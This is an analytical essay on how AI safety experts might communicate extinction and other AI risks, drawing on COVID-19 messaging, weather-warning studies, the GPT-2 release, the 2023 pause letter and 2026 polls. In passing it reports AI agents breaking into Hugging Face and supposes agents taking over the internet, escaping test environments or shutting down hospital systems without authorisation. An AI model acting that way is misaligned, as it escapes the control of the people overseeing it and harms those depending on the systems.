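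The mild outcome cannot explain all of this distrust, because some of it came first. *Who is sceptical about emerging public health threats?* cites British surveys from the early stages of the pandemic, when nobody knew how severe it would be. About half the public thought there was "too much fuss", and over two-thirds thought the media were exaggerating. People who believed this were less willing to be vaccinated or to wash their hands more often. In the Netherlands, trust in institutions fell at the peak of the crisis, according to research cited in *COVID-19 Conspiracies, Trust in Authorities, and Duty to Comply*.

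### AI warnings that critics call false alarms

Critics of AI safety often bring up GPT-2, which they remember as the language model that was "too dangerous to release". OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but initially declined to release it in full. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) made a more modest claim. It listed four ways people could misuse such models: to write misleading news, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake content, and automate spam and phishing. The company gave no probability for any of them, and called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment that might turn out to be wrong.

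According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, many AI researchers thought OpenAI was seeking publicity, while people working on AI policy mostly approved. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reported that some academics considered the model nothing special. The digital rights group EFF criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

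OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and published the full model in November 2019. In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Outside researchers had shown that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda, but OpenAI had seen little more than discussion of using it for spam. The company acknowledged it could not know about every threat.

Withholding the model probably prevented little misuse, if any, because several researchers reproduced all or part of OpenAI's work during those nine months, and anyone could use the smaller versions. But the precaution only delayed one model by nine months and made the research harder for others to check, so even a small chance of serious misuse could have justified it. The GPT-2 warning was therefore at most a false alarm about spam and propaganda, and it provides little evidence about warnings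 of extinction.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is a harder case. Its signatories called on AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the developers refused. They described AI as a possible "profound" risk to humanity and asked whether people should risk "loss of control of our civilization". But they gave no probability of harm and no date by which it would occur.

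Nobody paused, and a year later Aguirre (2024), writing for the institute in *The Pause Letter*, complained that the companies had, if anything, sped up. He acknowledged that new rules had been introduced that year, including the EU's AI Act and an American order that developers share safety test results. These may have reduced some risks, but they did not stop companies from training more powerful models. The preparedness paradox therefore cannot explain why no catastrophe followed.

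The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) observes that three years after the letter, "humans are still around". The letter did not predict extinction by 2026, so this does not show that it was wrong. The article also claims that most pessimists had retreated from warning about extinction to warning about jobs, but statements by Coxon and Hubinger three months later made that claim hard to maintain.

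The critics still have a point, because asking the whole industry to stop immediately implies that the danger is near or that waiting is very risky, and readers could not check either claim from the letter. Aguirre's list of the risks that motivated the letter included misinformation, job losses, biological and chemical weapons, the concentration of power "and many more". The list is so long and open-ended that supporters and critics can each claim to be right by picking a harm that did or didn't happen.

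### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

The AI researcher Gary Marcus worries that exaggerated claims about present systems will leave people unprepared for more capable ones. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he compares this to the story of the boy who cried wolf. Most of the evidence on whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings comes from studies of weather warnings.

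In one experiment, participants used temperature forecasts to decide whether to salt roads against ice, and some received advice from a computer program. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that participants trusted and followed the advice less when 38 of 56 recommendations to salt were false alarms, compared with 29 of 45. The effect was moderate, but the false alarm rate differed only slightly, at 68% compared with 64%. Participants trusted the more cautious advice less even though it missed fewer freezing nights, correctly recommending salt on 18 of them instead of 16.

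Tornado records suggest that false alarms can lead to more deaths. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American areas with different rates of false alarms. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths from a tornado were 12% to 29% higher. They adjusted for other differences, but the data do not show what residents thought when a warning came.

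Surveys suggest the opposite. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), by Lim, Liu and Egnoto, analysed four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. It reports that about 75% of American tornado warnings are false alarms, but the actual false alarm rate in a person's county did not predict whether they would take shelter. Residents mostly didn't know the rate, and they thought warnings were more accurate than they are. People may also overstate in a survey how well they would behave.

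False alarms probably do the most damage when people notice them and can't see a reason for them. In Carnation, Washington, a dam siren went off by mistake so often that one resident told Nautilus she would wait to find out whether it was real. A siren can only be on or off. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* suggests that compliance falls most when people take an alert as a prediction that keeps failing, and recommends presenting alerts as levels of risk, as fire services do. The temperature experiment found that warnings worked best when they included a probability, according to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*.

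These findings apply only loosely to AI. Everyone knows that tornadoes exist, and sheltering from one takes minutes. None of these studies tested a warning about something that has never happened, or a precaution as disruptive as halting a major industry. Both differences would probably make people less patient with false alarms about AI.

### How mistakes come to light

A wrong forecast of COVID-19 deaths usually came to light within weeks, but an undated warning about AI may never be shown wrong, because the catastrophe could always be a few years further off. This also prevents the expert who gives the warning from building a good track record. Listeners who keep hearing the same warning may lose interest, even if they can't point to a particular failure.

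Health agencies can recover from a false alarm because they keep their duties. The CDC lost its director in 1977 but continued to track diseases and advise on vaccines. The WHO kept its role under the International Health Regulations of recommending measures to governments when it declares an emergency. The false alarm of 1976 and the disappointment of 2009 evidently did no permanent damage to the CDC's reputation, since most Americans still trusted it in March 2020.

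No such duties protect a campaign group or an independent AI researcher. Legislators who decide that a researcher's warnings are worthless can stop inviting her, and she may never get the chance to show that they were mistaken. The UK AI Security Institute is better protected, because ministers would still need someone to test models after a mistaken warning.

### How to warn early

The advice to warn early carries over from public health to AI because precautions usually take time. But AI safety experts have little besides their record to earn trust with, so their warnings need to be specific enough to count towards it. An early warning should include a date, a probability and a description of what would count against it.

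Amodei's warning that a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet meets the first condition, because he gave a period of 6 to 12 months and anyone can check in September 2027 whether it has happened. But "could" might mean a probability of 2% or 60%, and a year without a takeover would be much more surprising at 60%. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's worst case in 2019 lacked a probability too. Hubinger gave both a period and a probability when he put the chance of extinction at more than 10% within a decade. But even he should expect no extinction in that time, so his warning also needs earlier signs that would make him more or less worried.

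In a more useful warning, an expert might give a 5% chance that, before the end of 2028, an AI agent will shut down a hospital's computers for at least a day without authorisation. She could add that she will lower her estimate for later years if two new generations of models, given the same access as their predecessors, no longer break out of their test environments. She should also say which precautions she expects people to take. If hospitals then disconnect their systems from AI agents and no shutdown occurs, observers will know that the precaution may be the reason.

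A single low-probability warning proves little, but a large number of them can show whether experts are exaggerating. If AI safety experts issue 100 warnings about unrelated events, each with a 5% probability, about five should come true. The chance that none will is only 0.6%, so if none did, that would be strong evidence of exaggeration, unless people had acted to prevent the harm. Even if five did come true, critics could still list the other 95, and the experts could answer them only if they had published the 5% estimate beforehand.

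## Saying what is known and what is not

An expert who publishes a 5% estimate for the harm she warns about admits that it will probably not happen. Many experts fear that such admissions make them look weak or incompetent. Health officials had the same worry in 2020 and often sounded surer than they were. Some risk communication specialists think this later made people trust the officials less.

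### What went wrong in COVID-19 communication

In late 2021, Peter Sandman, the adviser who described the suppressed smoking study, reviewed officials' mistakes in *8 things US pandemic communicators still get wrong*, a commentary for CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. The earliest mistake he listed was reassuring the public too much. American officials said there was no reason to think the virus was spreading significantly in the country, and were just as firm that it was not airborne. Some errors were inevitable with a new virus, but Sandman mainly objects that officials gave so little warning that they might be wrong. He thinks they should have proclaimed their uncertainty, because people who want a confident answer will miss a passing caveat.

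Sandman also accuses health officials of choosing what to say based on what it would make people do. He says Anthony Fauci has acknowledged making overly optimistic claims about herd immunity because Fauci thought the public was not ready to hear his real view. Sandman had warned his public health clients about this habit for decades. They replied that they could document lives saved by their less than honest messages, while he had little evidence that such messages damaged trust. He believes the pandemic provided that evidence, though he offers examples rather than measurements.

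The early advice on masks is the best-known example. In February 2020 the WHO said masks were unlikely to prevent infection and only sick people should wear them. By early April the CDC was recommending cloth face coverings. As *Science communication and public trust in science* explains, officials had wanted to save scarce medical masks for health workers, but the public heard that masks would not protect them. When the advice changed, some people concluded that the experts did not know, and others thought politics was driving the advice. An honest message would have been that nobody was confident how well cloth masks worked, but they were probably better than nothing. That message might not have stopped people from buying medical masks, but governments could restrict sales, and some did.

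Agencies often changed their advice without explaining why. Sandman describes health agency web pages that showed the date of the latest revision but not what had changed. In other cases officials attributed a change to new science when the evidence had been available for some time. After the SARS outbreak, the WHO hired Sandman's wife and colleague, Jody Lanard, to draft guidelines on communicating during outbreaks. It adopted five of her six principles and left out the one about admitting and apologising for errors.

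AI safety experts can make all of these mistakes. A researcher who privately puts the chance of extinction at 10% might speak only of "challenges" to seem reasonable to a minister, or quote the most frightening survey to interest a journalist. If she later lowers her estimate because of a reassuring result, she might quietly stop mentioning the old one. Announcing the change would help her credibility more, because listeners would see that evidence can change her mind.

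### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 participants and a trial on the BBC News website, all run to test whether candour makes people trust experts less.

In one experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 people unemployed. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or read that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower. All of them then rated their trust on a seven-point scale.

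| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Figure only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure and vague sentence | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The small drop in trust in the number when people saw a range could have been due to chance. To get a clearer answer, the researchers combined all four online experiments and expressed the effects as

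d = (average trust with uncertainty − average trust without it) / standard deviation.

Trust in the number fell with a range (d = −0.15) and fell more with a vague sentence (d = −0.55). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw only the number will trust it more than a randomly chosen person who saw the range about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean the range made no difference. With the vague sentence, this rises to about 65%. Trust in the source hardly changed with a range (d = −0.03) and fell slightly with a vague sentence (d = −0.21).

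In the BBC trial, 1,531 participants read a real news story about unemployment. Adding a range of 3.7% to 4.1% to the rate of 3.9% made the figure seem less certain, but had no detectable effect on trust in the figure or in the statisticians. In an experiment on migration figures, people with negative views of immigration trusted the numbers less, but they reacted to the stated uncertainty in much the same way as everyone else. This is encouraging for AI safety experts, because many of their listeners already have strong opinions about AI.

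The same research group repeated the test with COVID-19 statistics in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023). Between March and May 2020, the researchers told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught the virus needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and had no clear effect on trust in its source. A vague statement of uncertainty lowered trust in the number by 0.26 points and in the source by 0.12.

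Forecasts gave a similar result. In a second study of 2,309 British adults, about half read that COVID-19 was expected to kill about 591 people a day in the coming week, and the rest read how many it had killed each day in the past week. Adding a range (371 to 1,081 for the forecast) did not significantly affect trust in either figure or in the people who produced it.

In the experiments by Kerr and colleagues, however, communicating uncertainty never increased trust. They also cite a COVID-19 study in which people expressed less trust in scientists after seeing a forecast of deaths as a range instead of a single number. Candour is therefore justified because it gives people accurate information with little loss of trust, not because it makes experts more popular.

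These results are harder to apply to extinction risk. Kerr and colleagues distinguish direct uncertainty, which concerns the number itself, from indirect uncertainty, which concerns the quality of the evidence behind it, but their experiments varied only direct uncertainty. Their death forecast came from models that researchers could check against the next week's deaths, and its upper end was about three times its lower end. At the February 2026 summit for AI safety leaders, estimates ran from 5% to 95%, and nobody could check them.

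An expert who gave the chance of extinction as "8% to 12%" would therefore seem to know much more than she does. She would be more honest if she gave her estimate, called it a personal judgement, and said how widely other experts differ. Listeners might react worse to that than to a range around an unemployment figure. Giving them a number should still help, since in both sets of experiments people reacted worst to a bare statement that something was uncertain. She could also give the number in two forms, such as "5%, or 1 in 20", because the public's own estimates of extinction risk differ enormously depending on whether they are given as percentages or odds.

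### When candour weakens the case for action

Vaccines are a tougher test than unemployment figures, which few people have to act on. Honest information about side effects can put people off a vaccine that would protect them. Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues studied this problem in experiments published in 2021. The experiments had more than 13,000 participants, half Danish and half American, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

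Researchers compared vague, reassuring information about a COVID-19 vaccine with open information about its good or bad features. Openness about bad features made people less willing to be vaccinated but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to be vaccinated, and it reduced trust and made them more likely to believe conspiracy theories.

*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* supports the same conclusion with a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those, about 61% felt that key information was missing, and about 91% blamed communication they could not understand. This is weaker evidence than Petersen's, because people who have refused a vaccine may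 find it convenient to blame officials.

For an AI safety expert, the bad news is usually a weakness in her own case. She may have to admit that nobody has seen an AI system take over anything larger than a company's computers, or that future systems might be easier to control than she fears. Such admissions could lose votes for a law she supports. But if people respond as they did in Petersen's experiments, they will trust her more, and she will need that trust when she warns about the next model.

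Someone who thinks disaster is only a few years away may reject that trade-off, because trust in 2035 matters little if everyone is dead by then. But officials used the same reasoning to shape their messages in 2020, when they also believed that lives depended on immediate action, and they had to correct those messages within months, while the emergency was still going on. An AI safety expert who leaves out the weaknesses in her argument can expect her critics to point them out even sooner, perhaps at the same legislative hearing.

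### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Critics often say that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harm AI is already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. SciTechDaily's *Today’s AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds* (2025) reports that some participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present problems, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI.

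The headlines about catastrophe made participants more afraid of one but no less concerned about present harms, which worried them much more throughout. This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide among AI's dangers. It is weaker evidence about legislators and newspapers, which have limited time and space. For example, a parliamentary committee that devotes its only hearing to extinction has no hearing left for biased hiring software.

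Hoes and Gilardi varied the subject of the headlines. Their results therefore can't show whether people respond differently to a warning from an Anthropic employee than to one from a professor with no shares in AI, or whether "a 10% chance" persuades them more than "could". The older experiments on speakers who argue against their own interest suggest that who is speaking affects how people respond, but those experiments were not about AI.

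### What Americans say about the risk

How worried Americans seem about AI depends on what a poll asks. Majorities agreed that AI could threaten civilisation (Reuters, *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say*, 2023) and that its consequences would escape human control (Ipsos, *Most Americans support government regulation of AI*, 2025). Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were and got the highest figure, almost three in four (International Business Times, *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival*, 2026). Far fewer people called extinction likely in one poll (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026) or saw a high risk of it in another (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026).

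| Poll | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023 | AI could threaten civilisation | 61% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, August 2025 | AI will have unpredictable consequences that people ultimately cannot control | 67% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% of registered voters |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
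| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | High risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% |

Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity could truthfully say that it "could" threaten survival, that this concerns her, and that extinction is not likely. The figures of 61% in 2023, 73% in September 2026 and 33% in October therefore do not show that fear grew or that it later collapsed.

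The answers a poll offers can matter as much as its wording. In an Ipsos poll for ABC in October, 57% of Americans said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good, so nearly everyone took a side. A month earlier, a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults found that 39% thought AI was having a negative impact and 11% a positive one. The rest were unsure or did not answer, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

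A forced choice can also hide what people want. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of other countries, and 23% said the opposite. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most people in a survey of 2,051 adults that same week thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, and that they also favoured slowing AI down over stopping it. Many Americans apparently want to slow AI development and still stay ahead of China.

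Even people who think extinction is likely seldom treat AI as a political priority. In the poll that Jain describes, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two top issues. 25% of voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI, and about 2% did both. So roughly 7% of those who expected extinction named AI, compared with about 5% of everyone else, a difference too small to mean much after rounding. In Gallup polls, only about half a percent of Americans name AI or advancing technology as the most important issue.

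Some people may call extinction likely without having thought much about it. Others may believe it but see nothing they can do about it, or have more urgent problems such as rent. The polls do not show public panic. People also worry more about familiar dangers than about extinction. In October, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems and 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, about twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction.

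### The dispute over tone

On 21 September 2026, several members of the International Scientific Panel on AI, an independent body that informs the United Nations, criticised apocalyptic language about AI. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* reports that a journalist had asked them about warnings such as Jacob Coxon's claim that AI developers believed AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". An engineer who left Google DeepMind in July had said it might already be too late to prevent AI from killing everyone.

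Joelle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive on the panel, replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Her employer would benefit from a calmer public, but that does not make her wrong. Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, complained that people had long talked as though AI would either kill everyone or hardly matter.

Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, wanted experts to separate what they know about AI risks from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate" from the evidence. Experts know, for example, that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Amodei's fear that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet is an extrapolation, and the fear of human extinction extrapolates much further. Bengio was not asking experts to keep quiet about extinction, since he signed the 2023 statement on it and told the journalists that the discussion should cover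 how severe the risks are. But he warned that when experts shout, "someone else can also shout very loudly". ABC News reports that Donald Trump, for instance, has called warnings about AI a "hoax".

Others think that calm wording can itself mislead people, as Sandman argued about COVID-19. He holds that officials should tell the public about any scenario likely enough to plan for, and that "unrealistic calm" should never be the goal. He concludes that if people are less alarmed than the agency advising them, the agency's messages must be too reassuring. He adds that hearing the worst case can calm people who had imagined something worse.

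On that view, Evan Hubinger was right to state his estimate of more than 10% openly. If he had spoken only of "safety challenges", most listeners would have assumed that he thought the risk was far smaller. Coxon's phrase "could kill us all" gives no probability, and a frightened reader might take it to mean that death is almost certain.

Bengio's and Sandman's positions are compatible in principle, since an expert can say both that extinction is a serious possibility and that she is extrapolating. In practice, the alarming half is repeated more widely, as happened in the headlines about Hubinger. Experts can make this less likely by putting the number and the doubt in the same sentence, as in "I'd guess 10%, but I have no data that could prove me wrong."

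### Whether AI safety experts should avoid alarm

The advice to be candid about uncertainty applies to AI more fully than most advice from the pandemic. Experts can follow it without official authority or outcome data, and the experiments suggest that it reduces trust only slightly when they express uncertainty in numbers. The main change is that AI safety experts need to say more about how limited their evidence is.

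The advice to avoid alarming people carries over less well. Health officials had practical reasons to keep the public calm in early 2020, because panic buying could leave hospitals without masks. AI safety experts don't have those reasons. Fear of AI doesn't create shortages of supplies that doctors need, and most Americans rank AI far below other issues. An expert who understates her estimate to avoid scaring people would repeat the first communication error of COVID-19 without the officials' excuse.

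There are good reasons to doubt that more alarm would help. Sandman lists "panicking and overreacting" directly after too much reassurance among the early pandemic mistakes, so the pandemic gives little support for frightening people. Nearly three-quarters of Americans already say they are concerned about human survival, and those who expect extinction are barely more likely than others to make AI a priority. Stronger warnings might therefore add distress and the risk of a false alarm without winning much political support. People frightened of AI can also do little beyond writing to a politician, whereas people in March 2020 could protect themselves by staying at home.

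Alarm could also divide the public by party. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 24% of Republicans. CBS News found that views on AI did not closely follow party, so the division may be limited to some questions. If it spreads to others, half the country could stop listening to AI safety experts, as happened with health officials.

Alarming predictions do attract attention, however. Coxon's prediction got far more than the summer's hacks, even though the hacks had actually happened. By 20 September, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. But the same alarm may frighten legislators into passing a bad law.

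These objections are good reasons not to exaggerate but weak reasons not to state an alarming estimate plainly. An expert who believes there is a 10% chance of extinction misleads people if she says that AI will kill everyone, or only that it "raises important questions". Her listeners should come away with roughly the probability she has in mind. Researchers could test a warning by showing it to people and asking what probability they think the speaker meant. She would need to tone the warning down if most answered 60%, and make it more alarming if most answered 1%.
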